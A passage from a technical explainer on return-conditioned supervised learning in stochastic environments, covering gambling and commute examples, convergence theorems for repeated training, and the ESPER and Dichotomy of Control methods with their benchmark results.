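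The correlation measures *alignment*, meaning whether the actions most likely to meet the criterion are also the ones with the highest average return. A proxy that separates the actions more sharply than the objective does makes the policy change more. The alignment determines whether that change helps. The gambling environment gives these results:

| What counts as success | Long shot | Small gamble | Safe action | Average payoff | Action-influence | Alignment |
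|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 26% | 32% | 42% | −1.69 | 0.037 | 1 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.375 | 0.125 | 0.91 |
| Payoff of exactly 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Payoff of exactly 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5 | 2 | −0.81 |

Conditioning on exactly 1 raises the average by 2 points, compared with 0.47 for the faithful label. The ratio of the two improvements is 4.24, the product of √(0.67/0.037) and 0.995. Conditioning on 5 has the highest action-influence because only one action can meet the criterion. That action has the lowest average payoff, so the alignment is negative and the average falls by 2.83.

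The faithful label is therefore safe but slow, while a proxy can be much better or much worse. Action-influence alone doesn't show which, because the most harmful criterion in the table has the highest action-influence. To check whether a proxy is aligned with return, the operator would need to know each action's average return, which value-based methods estimate. An operator with good estimates of those averages could use them to choose the action directly.

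### Moderate and extreme thresholds

In the drivers' log, the effect changes as the threshold rises. The drivers averaged 18 points, and the best possible average without a radio is 20. If a return of at least 10 counts as a success, the imitating driver takes the centre one morning in three, always turns off at a jam, and averages 19.2. The faithful label happens to produce the same policy. With a threshold of 20, she takes the centre one morning in seven and averages 19.3. With a threshold of 40, she takes it every morning and averages 15. At thresholds of 20 and 40, no trip through a jam counts as a success, so these figures assume that she does what the logged drivers did at a jam.

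Russo illustrates the same pattern with a slot machine that has 100 arms, each paying between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, with most payoffs near 0 or 1, and differ in how extreme their payoffs are. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and most of its payoffs are close to that. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often. Moderate to high thresholds improve the average payoff by much more than the faithful label does. Beyond a certain point, higher thresholds lead to more pulls of arms with volatile payoffs, and the average falls below the behaviour policy's.

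These figures assume that all 99 ordinary arms are equally volatile, at the middle of Russo's range. The behaviour policy has an average reward of 0.504, and the faithful label raises this to 0.507. The good arm gives a reward above 0.8 on 92% of pulls, and an ordinary arm does so on 30%. A threshold of 0.8 therefore triples the good arm's share of the pulls, from 1% to 3%, and raises the average reward to 0.512. At a threshold of about 0.97, all the arms are equally likely to exceed it and the benefit disappears. At 0.99, an ordinary arm exceeds the threshold on 6.4% of pulls and the good arm on only 1.5%. The policy then almost never pulls the good arm, and its average reward falls to 0.501.

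The harm in this example is small, because a policy that never pulled the good arm would still average 0.5. The harm can be much larger when the volatile action also has a low average return, as in the gambling environment. Russo concludes that the failures that Paster et al. and others found come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective.

### Imperfect imitation

The guarantee applies to a policy that reproduces π⁺ exactly, which would take unlimited data and a perfect fit. If a log from the two-armed machine contained 1,000 successes, more of them would come from the worse arm than from the better one over a third of the time, by chance. In those cases, a policy that copied the proportions would be slightly worse than the behaviour policy.

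Russo gives one result for imperfect networks. Let Δ be the amount by which the network's prediction loss on successful trajectories exceeds the lowest possible loss. Its success rate then differs from that of π⁺ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}, \qquad M = \max_s \frac{d_{\pi^+}(s)}{d^+_\mu(s)}$$

M measures how often the imitating policy visits a state relative to how often that state occurs in the successful trajectories. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but his proof uses the version here.) M is 1 in a deterministic environment and grows when the successful trajectories contain few of the unlucky states that the policy will encounter.

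When the firm counts returns of at least 10 as successes, M is 1.125, because the imitating driver meets a jam on 25% of mornings, while only 22% of the successful trips included one. An excess loss of 0.02 could then lower her success rate by up to 10.6 percentage points, to 89.4%, slightly below the 90% in the log. The guarantee of no harm therefore does not necessarily hold for a network that fits the data well but imperfectly. Apart from this bound, Russo does not analyse finite data, the choice of network or large-scale training.

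The guarantee also assumes one fixed behaviour policy. If several policies produced the log, the state has to include the whole history so far. The improvement is always measured against the policy that produced the data. When a program pools trajectories collected for many goals, this baseline is a mixture, which may be worse at a given goal than the policy already trained for it. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that when imitation is used in such a multi-task setting, performance can decline from one round of training to the next. They also describe a simple modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

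## What happens when the training loop is repeated

Russo's guarantee covers one round of training, and Decision Transformer stops after one. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses each new policy to collect training data for the next. A policy that repeats lucky actions will usually get worse results, but training on those results doesn't correct it, because the program labels each result with the return it actually got. If the firm asks for 40 points every morning, three trips in four meet a jam, and these become examples of how to score 10 or 0. The trips that return 40 still all go through the centre, so the next policy takes the centre too.

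### One target, many rounds

Repetition can help if the operator keeps asking for the same well-chosen target. Suppose the operator in the gambling environment asks for a payoff of 1 in every round, and each policy learns only from its predecessor's plays. Each round then multiplies each action's probability by that action's chance of paying 1 and normalizes the results.

| Rounds of training | Long shot | Small gamble | Safe action | Average payoff |
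|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 |

No target could raise the average above −0.17 in one round, but ten rounds come close to the best possible result. The policy chooses the small gamble less often in each round after the first because the gamble hits the target only half as often as the safe action.

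Brun and Sun prove that this happens generally, a question Russo had left open. If the criterion for success stays fixed and each update is exact, the success rate never falls from one round to the next. It converges to the best rate achievable with the actions the initial policy sometimes took, even in a stochastic environment. Convergence can be slow. On Russo's two-armed machine, where the arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the policy needs 230 rounds before it pulls the better arm 99% of the time.

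The theorem concerns the chance of meeting the criterion, which may not be what the operator wants. With a target of 5, only the long shot remains after the first round. Later rounds can't bring the other actions back, so the average return stays at −5. Repeating the loop favours the most reliable way of hitting a target, but it can't raise the average return when only a bad gamble can hit that target.

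### Training for many goals at once

Most of these programs train for many targets at once and relabel every trajectory with whatever it achieved. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied a version they call goal-conditioned supervised learning, which uses a state the agent reached as the label instead of a return. In each round, the program draws a goal and runs the current policy towards it. It then relabels every stretch of the trajectory with the state where that stretch ended and the number of steps it took. Finally, it trains the next policy on all the relabelled data so far.

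The objective J is the probability of being at the requested goal when the episode ends, averaged over goals. Arriving early does not increase J, so a reliable detour scores higher than a risky shortcut. Like reward-conditioned policies, the method treats a trajectory that missed its goal as optimal for the goal it did reach, although in both cases the outcome may have been due to chance.

Ghosh and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the objective:

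$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,d^2 + C$$

Training maximises $J_{\text{GCSL}}$, the total log-probability of a trajectory's actions given the state it reached, averaged over trajectories. T is the number of steps, d is the largest difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities, and C does not depend on the new policy. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, as long as the policy doesn't change too much. The success rate can still fall if it starts well above the bound. Ghosh and colleagues show that the gap due to relabelling disappears if no trajectories need relabelling, or if those that do have the same distribution as those that reached the goal they were given.

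In deterministic environments, a policy that fits the relabelled data perfectly is provably optimal, even without further rounds, if the policy that collected the data has some chance of taking every action.

### A perfect policy that gets worse

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step environment in which the loop fails. The agent starts in state 0 and can choose "stay" or "move". Staying leaves it in state 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise puts it in state 1. Moving takes it to state 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in state 0. The operator asks for each state half the time. The best policy stays when asked for state 0 and moves when asked for state 1, which succeeds 60% of the time.

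Suppose that training starts from this best policy and that the program collects 1,000 episodes.

| Request | Action | Ended in state 0 | Ended in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | stay, 500 times | 300 | 200 |
| State 1 | move, 500 times | 200 | 300 |

The program now discards the requests and labels each episode with the state where it ended. Of the 500 episodes that ended in state 0, the agent stayed in 300 and moved in 200. The next policy therefore stays only 60% of the time when the operator asks for state 0. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

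In the next round, the policy again stays 500 times and moves 500 times in total, so the relabelled data have the same proportions and the policy doesn't change again. Starting from random actions leads to the same result, with success rising from 50% to 52% and stopping there. The policy settles after one round, so "diverge" in the paper's title doesn't mean that it keeps changing. But a round of training can make the policy worse, and it settles short of the optimum even with more data or more rounds.

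The same failure occurs beyond this example. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy cannot converge to the optimum whenever, with one step left in some state, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching each goal. In the example, the training data combine the actions taken for both goals, so both requests start from the same odds of staying. A request can multiply or divide those odds by at most 1.5, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. To stay almost always for one goal, the policy would need data in which almost every action is staying, but to move almost always for the other, it would need data in which almost every action is moving.

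Russo's guarantee still holds here, but the baseline is now the pooled behaviour, which stays half the time whatever the request. That behaviour reaches either goal 50% of the time, and imitating its successes raises this to 52%, exactly as his formula predicts. The policy that scored 60% used the request to choose its action, but relabelling removed the record of which request went with which action.

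If the program trained only on episodes that reached the goal originally requested, each goal would keep its own baseline. Starting from random actions, the program would succeed 52% of the time after one round, 53.8% after two, 57.7% after five and 59.7% after ten. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) notes that this restriction turns the method into reward-weighted regression, which always converges to an optimal policy. The restriction also discards every failed episode, and relabelling was attractive because it could learn from those.

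### Undoing the average

In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach and colleagues separate each round into two operations. Writing β(a | s, g) for the current policy's response to goal g, the round computes

$$\bar\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s, g), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \bar\beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a,g)$$

On the left, the round averages the policy's responses over all the goals it might have been pursuing in that state. On the right, it reweights the average by each action's estimated success at goal g, which can only improve on the average. The round helps overall if the reweighting improves the policy more than the averaging worsens it. Averaging does no harm if different goals take the agent through different states, and it can reduce noise if they require similar actions. It does harm when goals share states but require different actions.

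Repeated training tends to harm performance on goals that the operator rarely requests. In a small navigation task, the operator asked for a blue goal nine times as often as an orange one, so most of the pooled actions led towards blue. Repeated training produced a nearly optimal policy for blue but not for orange, even though every update was exact.

Such failures can also occur when nothing is random. The labels in this analysis don't include how many steps the agent took to reach a goal, so a slow route can count as an example of reaching it. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the number of steps left.

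To remove the averaging, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second network, $\pi_N$, to predict actions from the state alone. The ratio of the two networks' predictions is proportional to Q, so it can reweight the current policy for each goal separately:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

In the two-state example, the relabelled policy stays 60% of the time for state 0 and $\pi_N$ stays 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.2 for staying and 0.8 for moving. A policy that already stays every time for state 0 therefore does not change. Starting from random actions, the normalised method improves exactly as fast as training only on the requested successes, but uses every episode.

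Tasks with more than one step have a further problem, because Q describes what happens if the agent continues with the pooled behaviour. For their convergence proof, Eysenbach and colleagues relabel a trajectory only if the policy for its new goal would have produced it with nearly the same probability as the policy that actually produced it. If those probabilities may differ by a fraction ε, the final policy is within 2γε/(1−γ)² of optimal, on a scale where success is worth at most 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 19,800ε, so it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.00005. They did not use this filter in their main experiments.

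On the robot and navigation tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used, normalisation gave a median improvement of only 3%. It helped much more when the data were uneven. The median improvement was 149% when the behaviour policy took a trained agent's preferred action only 5% of the time, and 62% when the range of goals was narrower. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the standard tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform.

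Normalisation isn't necessary if the operator cares about only one outcome. The operator only needs to request that outcome whenever the program collects data, because there are no other goals to average over. With exact updates, this leads to the optimal policy for that outcome, in agreement with Brun and Sun's theorem.

### Environments with a little randomness

The loss in the two-state example shrinks as the environment becomes more predictable. If each action works as intended 99% of the time instead of 60%, the loop settles at 98.02%, just below the best possible 99%. In 2025, Štrupl and colleagues studied whether this holds in general, assuming finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and a perfect fit.

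In a deterministic environment, one round of training is enough to produce an optimal policy, and further rounds provably keep it optimal. In a nearly deterministic environment, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds is close to optimal, but a trace of noise can still change the action probabilities abruptly. If two actions are both certain to reach a goal without noise, adding a little may change how often the policy chooses each, though this hardly affects its success rate.

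When the environment is already random, a tiny change in the odds can make the success rate itself jump. Adding a third goal to the two-state example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the operator also requests a state 2, as often as each of the others, and neither action ever leads there. No episode has that label, so assume the policy chooses either action with equal probability when it receives that request. Success on the other two goals stays at 52%.

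Now suppose staying leads to state 2 once in a million tries. With unlimited data, a few episodes have the label "state 2", and the agent stayed in all of them. The next policy therefore stays every time the operator asks for state 2, which raises the share of staying in the pooled data from a half to two thirds. This makes staying more likely under the other requests too, and each further round increases the shift. Eventually the policy ignores the request and always stays. It then succeeds on 60% of requests for state 0 and 40% of requests for state 1, an average of 50%, which is the same as acting at random.

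If staying and moving otherwise worked perfectly, the same rare event would do almost no harm. The agent would have stayed in practically every episode that ended in state 0 and moved in every one that ended in state 1, whatever each action's share of the pool.

Results for an unlimited number of rounds are harder to obtain. Štrupl and colleagues prove, in two special cases, that the policy stays near-optimal when the environment is close to a deterministic one. One of these cases requires the deterministic environment to have a unique optimal policy. They also prove the general case if the program mixes some random action into each new policy, but leave it open otherwise.

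Their analysis also uses this mixture to approximate Online Decision Transformer, which Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced in *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) to let a Decision Transformer keep learning after its offline training. The program collects new trajectories, labels them with the returns they actually earned and trains on them. The new data gradually replace the old log, as *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes. Training also includes an entropy term that rewards varied actions. According to *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), this encourages exploration in a method that would otherwise stay close to its data. Zheng and colleagues report results competitive with the best methods on D4RL and much larger gains from the online phase.

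To fit Online Decision Transformer into their framework, Štrupl and colleagues treat the recent history as a single state, fix the episode length, drop the stored data from earlier rounds and replace the entropy term with random actions. Their guarantees therefore apply to an idealised version of the program. The researchers also consider the online version unstable in random environments, as Decision Transformer is.

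Their analysis keeps the distribution of requests fixed, whereas Srivastava and colleagues' program raises its requests as its stored episodes improve. Raising the requests can help if the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The store then fills with successes, every request becomes 1, and training converges as reward-weighted regression does. It can hurt if high returns are unlikely even with the best actions and attempts at them often end badly, as in the driver's case. If the program stores only her best 50 trips, every later request is for 40, and she never takes the ring road again.

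## Experiments with chance, and labels that exclude it

A return of 40 in the drivers' log depends on both the choice of route and the state of the bridge, but RCSL treats it as a result of the route alone. In 2022, two research groups kept the supervised training but changed the label to reflect what the agent did and exclude its luck. They also built new test tasks, because the standard benchmarks have too little randomness to show whether this helps.

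### ESPER

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), builds on their theorem that a policy can reliably reach goals that are independent of the environment's randomness. ESPER sorts trajectories into clusters that reflect the agent's behaviour but not this randomness, and labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster.

The sorting takes three networks. A clustering network reads the states and actions of a trajectory and gives a probability for each cluster, and the program draws one cluster from these probabilities. An action predictor then guesses each action from the state and the cluster, and a transition predictor guesses each next state from the history and the cluster. The clustering and action networks minimise

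$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) \;+\; \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau))\big]$$

where I(τ) is the cluster and the two β's set the balance between the terms. The second term penalises clusters that help predict the next state. On its own, it would allow a single cluster for all trajectories, which reveals nothing about chance but nothing about behaviour either. The first term prevents this by favouring clusters that help predict the actions. Meanwhile, the transition predictor trains to make its own predictions as accurate as possible, and the program alternates between the two objectives. This is *adversarial training*, in which one network improves at another's expense.

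If the clusters grouped the drivers' trips by return, the cluster of any trip through the centre would show whether the bridge was clear. The transition predictor's average loss at that step would fall to 0, from 0.56 for a predictor given only the one-in-four odds, and the clustering network would incur a penalty. Grouping trips by what the driver did at a jam has the same fault, because every trip in a "turned off" cluster must have met a jam. Clusters without this fault represent the drivers' habits.

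| Habit | Trips | Clear bridge | Jammed bridge | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 300 | – | – | 20 |
| Centre, turning off at jams | 133 | 33 | 100 | 17.5 |
| Centre, queueing at jams | 67 | 17 | 50 | 10 |

A trip over a clear bridge doesn't show what the driver would have done at a jam. The clustering network therefore has to divide these trips at random, two thirds to one habit and one third to the other. A quarter of the trips in each centre cluster then cross a clear bridge, which matches the true proportion.

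In the second phase, another network learns to predict the return from the cluster. It minimises squared error, so its best prediction is the cluster's average return. The third phase is ordinary RCSL with these averages as labels. The highest label in the drivers' log is now 20 instead of 40, and a driver who asks for 20 takes the ring road.

Tasks with several steps need a label at each step, so the program also computes averages for the rest of the trajectory at each step. In the drivers' log, turning off at a jam gets a label of 20, and driving over a clear bridge gets a label of 50. Decision Transformer's rule for updating the target doesn't fit these labels. After the first leg, it would raise a target of 17.5 to 27.5, which is too high at a jam and too low at a clear bridge. The rule adjusts the target only for the rewards received so far, but the traffic also changes what the driver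 can expect.

### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks, each with a best possible average return of 1. One was the gambling environment, which offers a long shot, a small gamble and a safe action. They recorded 100,000 random choices there.

In Connect Four, the agent scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first, so it can guarantee a win by playing perfectly. It can also try to win by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column and hoping that the opponent doesn't block them. The dataset has a million steps, half from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only plays on the right.

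In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four board. Two equal tiles merge into one of double the value, and a new tile appears in a random place after every move. The full game can take billions of steps to learn, so Paster and colleagues ended it at the 128 tile, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The average return is therefore the share of games won. The five million recorded steps come from a random player and a trained expert.

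The scores below are averages over three training runs, with the target return tuned for the best result. Return-conditioning here means Decision Transformer. ESPER uses the same transformer but trains it on different labels.

| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 (see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

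The gambling result agrees with the theory. The formula gives −0.17 as the best that return-conditioning can do, and the measured −0.02 differs from this by less than the spread between runs, which is 0.24. CQL, which estimates each action's average return, easily finds the safe action.

The paper reports inconsistent Connect Four scores for return-conditioning. The main table gives 0.8, but the text puts the limit at 0.2, which it equates with winning 60% of games. A separate table, for policies that use a plain network instead of a transformer, gives 0.24. The two kinds of network score within 0.03 of each other on the other two tasks, so the lower Connect Four figure is more likely to be correct. Return-conditioning beats CQL if its score is 0.8 but does far worse if it is 0.2. ESPER comes first either way, scoring 0.99 with both kinds of network.

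Return-conditioning fails in 2048 because it improves too little on the data, whereas in the gambling task it leads to choosing a bad gamble. The only returns in 2048 are 0 and 1, so conditioning on a return of 1 means imitating the games that were won, and winning is also the objective. By Russo's theorem, exact imitation of the wins can't do worse than the data. But the improvement is small because the result of a single game is weak evidence about who played it, since the random player sometimes wins and the expert sometimes loses.

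ESPER's labels separate the players better. Paster and colleagues found that the labels matched the performance of the two policies that generated the data, so asking for the highest label is close to asking for the expert's play. By changing the target, they could make the ESPER agent win from 30% to 80% of its games. This helps an operator who can't try different targets in the real environment. ESPER's lead over CQL is less certain, since the spreads are 0.06 and 0.09 over only three runs.

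More data, which did nothing for the return-conditioned agent, brought ESPER's results closer to the returns requested.

Paster and colleagues also checked that ESPER's advantage comes from removing chance from the labels. They trained several agents with different settings on the gambling task and measured how well the transition predictor did with each agent's clusters. Agents performed worse when their clusters made the next state easier to predict.

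### Deterministic tasks and the cost of clustering

In a deterministic environment, the clusters can't make the transition predictor more accurate, so the penalty has no effect. The best clustering then gives each trajectory its own cluster, labelled with that trajectory's return, and ESPER becomes ordinary return-conditioning. The results on the nine D4RL walking datasets are consistent with this, with average scores of 64.2 for ESPER, 62.7 for Decision Transformer and 63.8 for CQL.

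The averages are similar, but some individual scores differ widely. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, ESPER scored 67 and Decision Transformer 43, whereas on the medium-replay data for Hopper, ESPER scored 50 and Decision Transformer 62. Decision Transformer and CQL also look weaker here than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues reported 74.7 for Decision Transformer on these nine tasks, and Emmons and colleagues got 80.6 from CQL on the corrected datasets. The check shows that ESPER does little harm on average when chance is absent, but not that it competes with the best methods there.

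ESPER gives up much of the simplicity that made RCSL attractive. It has to learn how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail if the transition predictor is poor. A weak predictor can't use the information about luck that the clusters contain, so the clustering network isn't penalized for including it. Adversarial training is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Different training runs can produce different clusters from the same data, which affects the final policy.

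Paster and colleagues tuned the balance between the two β's and the number of clusters separately for each task. The gambling task used eight clusters. For the two games, the clustering network used four variables with 32 possible values each, which allows about a million combinations. An operator with only a fixed log would have to choose these settings without trying the resulting policies. Each training run takes about an hour on one modest graphics processor.

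### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues named their method after the Stoic distinction between what people can and cannot control. Instead of a return, its label is a list of numbers, z, which an encoder network produces by compressing the part of the trajectory that follows the current step. This list is called a *latent variable* because it doesn't appear in the data. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history, the state and z.

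Left to itself, the encoder would include anything that helps predict the actions, including information about luck. In the drivers' log, a code for a jam would help predict that the driver turned off. Yang and colleagues therefore impose two constraints at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. It is zero only when knowing the first doesn't help at all. Here, once the history, state and action are given, z must not further help predict the reward or the next state. It may still contain information about the agent's later choices. On the drivers' log, z could encode the same three habits that ESPER's clusters represent.

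The method can't compute mutual information directly, so it trains another network to distinguish real outcomes from random ones. This network receives the history, the action, z, and a reward and next state that either actually followed or were drawn from elsewhere in the data. Training penalises the encoder when z makes the real outcome easier to recognise. The encoder and this network have opposite objectives, so the training is adversarial, as it is in ESPER.

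Since z has no obvious meaning, an operator can't ask for a high value of it. Yang and colleagues therefore train two more components to choose z. One learns which values of z are likely from a given starting state. The other, V(z), learns to predict the average return of trajectories with a given z, lucky and unlucky alike. At run time, the program draws many candidates for z, computes V for each and gives the policy the candidate with the highest estimate. For the driver, the estimates would be 20, 17.5 and 10, and the program would choose the ring road without anyone setting a target return.

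Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals the average return the policy earns with that z if the constraints hold exactly and the networks fit perfectly. With imperfect networks, choosing the highest of many estimates favours overestimates, as in Q-learning.

An older approach limits the *total* information that z can carry about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces a bad trade-off because the limit doesn't distinguish actions from luck. A tight limit prevents z from describing varied behaviour, while a loose one lets z also describe events that the agent can't reproduce. They call this approach a future VAE (variational autoencoder) and used it as a second baseline beside Decision Transformer.

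### Objections to averaging returns

Yang and colleagues make two criticisms of ESPER besides their counterexample to its original theorem. The first is that it does not account for random rewards, because it penalises only predictions of the next state. This objection seems weaker against ESPER's published pseudocode than against its theory, because in the pseudocode the clustering network receives states and actions but no rewards. If one customer in ten tips, and the tip doesn't affect later states or actions, it can't affect the choice of cluster, and averaging the returns within each cluster removes the variation it causes.

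Their other criticism applies to any label that is a single number. Two different behaviors can have the same average return, and ESPER then gives them the same label. If two styles of play both win half their games but require different moves, a policy trained on that label will mix them, and the mixture may win less often than either. Dichotomy of Control can give each style its own z.

### Slippery ice and noisy robots

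Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on three kinds of task, with five random seeds each. The simplest was a choice between a rare good action and a common bad one, where RCSL favours neither. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average in every version of this task tested. When the good action succeeded 90% of the time, the best possible average was 0.9, and RCSL averaged 0.5. The future VAE did about as well as Dichotomy of Control when the good action was rare, but became sensitive to its settings when the two actions were nearly equal.

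In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice and may slip to either side of its intended direction. Yang and colleagues varied the chance of slipping and recorded 100 trajectories from a trained agent at each level. They also made the agent act at random on 30%, 50% or 70% of steps.

When 30% of the recorded actions were random, all three methods performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, Decision Transformer and the future VAE did little better than behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. The results therefore depended on the quality of the recorded behaviour as well as the amount of luck in the task. When most of that behaviour is good, imitation works well even on slippery ice, and a better label makes little difference.

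The remaining tests used simulated robots. For Reacher (a robot arm), Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, they added noise to each action before it reached the physics simulator. For AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze), they added noise to a tenth of the rewards instead. Dichotomy of Control and the future VAE generally did better than Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control helped more on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The future VAE failed on Reacher with one standard setting. The data for each of the four robots with noisy actions came from a single well-trained policy, so these tests show less than FrozenLake does about whether a method can separate good behaviour from good luck.

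Dichotomy of Control needs four components besides the policy, but it needed less tuning than the future VAE. Yang and colleagues used the same penalty weight for it on every task, whereas they chose the VAE's penalty weight from three values. They acknowledge that Dichotomy of Control still can't reliably join the good parts of different trajectories.

### When the odds change

ESPER's averages are correct only for the odds in its training data. Tang and Marques trained ESPER on a different Connect Four dataset, which mixed nearly random play with nearly perfect play, and then changed the opponent. ESPER did better than Decision Transformer, so averaging still helped. But its average return ranged from 0.44 to −0.98 across the four test conditions, and at −0.98 it lost almost every game. Tang and Marques attribute this to overfitting, because the cluster averages come from games against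 the recorded opponents. A strategy that beat weak players gets a high label even if a stronger player would beat it.

Later researchers have reused the 2048 dataset. *ACT* (2023) used it to test labels based on advantages. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to test a more compact network that receives only the latest return-to-go. It performed no worse than Decision Transformer, and they conclude that their design suits highly stochastic tasks. However, ESPER had already beaten Decision Transformer on this dataset, and the new network still conditions on observed returns. The result shows that the smaller input does no harm, but not that the design corrects for luck in those returns.

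### A mobile phone network

More recent experiments show milder failures than the 2022 tasks. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) simulates three base stations serving five moving phone users. At each step, the agent can raise, lower or keep the signal strength that each station requires before a user connects. If the requirement is too high, nobody connects, and if it is too low, users share each station's capacity with too many others. The reward is the users' average satisfaction with their data rates.

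The dataset contains 500 trajectories from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. In one version of the task, users stay near certain places, and in the other, they move at random over the whole area. With more movement, the mediocre policy sometimes outscored the expert by chance, which should mislead RCSL. In the table, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's average. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over 30 test runs.

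| Method | Limited movement | High movement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 94.6 (13) | 84.8 (47) | −9.8 |
| Decision Transformer with a learned critic | 95.6 (10) | 83.0 (51) | −12.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 95.1 (10) | 81.5 (52) | −13.6 |

Helson and colleagues conclude that CQL is more robust to chance and recommend it as the default. The order of the scores fits that conclusion, but the scores alone can't establish it. CQL leads Decision Transformer by 3.3 points, while each average in the high-movement column has a standard error of about 9 points, given a standard deviation of about 50 and only 30 runs.

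Decision Transformer may have performed well for other reasons. Helson and colleagues point out that users walk in straight lines between destinations, so an agent that remembers earlier signal strengths can predict where they are going. CQL uses only the current state. Also, half the data came from the expert, so imitating the more successful trajectories would often mean imitating the expert.

They wrongly cite the ESPER paper as showing Decision Transformer ahead of CQL on 2048, where it reports scores of 0.57 for Decision Transformer and 0.70 for CQL. They also report that *ACT* added noise to the actions in the D4RL tasks and found CQL consistently ahead of Decision Transformer.

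### Random demand in a shop

In Rawat's pricing simulation, RCSL did better than the value-based methods even though demand was random. Customers arrive at one of four average rates, which change over time, and each unsold item costs the shop 2 dollars at the end. Each method learned from 500 recorded seasons, and the scores are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Share of the best possible average |
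|---|---|
| Small return-conditioned network | 97.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |
| IQL | 91.8% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7% |

Fitted Q-iteration, which has no protection against overestimating the value of actions, does badly, as value-based methods can with a fixed dataset. The other methods rank as they do largely because the logged prices are near-optimal, which helps any method that imitates them. Rawat writes that both return-conditioned methods improve on behaviour cloning, but in the table Decision Transformer is slightly below it, and the small network's lead is within the margin of error.

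An earlier version of the simulation shows how much such a comparison depends on the log. In its log, the shop charged the top price of 10 about 85% of the time, whatever the demand. Decision Transformer, the small return-conditioned network, behaviour cloning and one of the value-based methods all learned to charge 10 every time, and earned the same return.

Rawat then made the recorded prices more random. When 5% or 30% of them were random, the two return-conditioned methods matched behaviour cloning. When 90% were random, both fell to 86% of the best possible average, while behaviour cloning, which ignores returns, stayed at 95% or more and CQL near 92%. Rawat attributes the drop to extrapolation, because the data then offered little guidance for such a high target. Luck could produce the same pattern, since a season with many customers brings a high return even at poor prices, and the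 experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

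## Labels taken from estimated values

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control search the data for a description of behaviour that leaves out luck. A more direct fix is to label each action with its estimated expected return. In the gambling environment, the average returns are −5 for the long shot, −2.5 for the small gamble and 1 for the safe action. Every long shot gets the label −5, including those that won. Only the safe action has the label 1, so a policy conditioned on 1 takes it every time and earns the best possible average return.

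This works no matter how rarely the behaviour policy took the best action. If the label depends only on the state and the action, each action in a given state has a single label, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on a label gives zero probability to every action with a different one. The rare good action that RCSL chose only half the time now has the label 0.99, and the bad action has 0.01, so conditioning on 0.99 always selects the good action.

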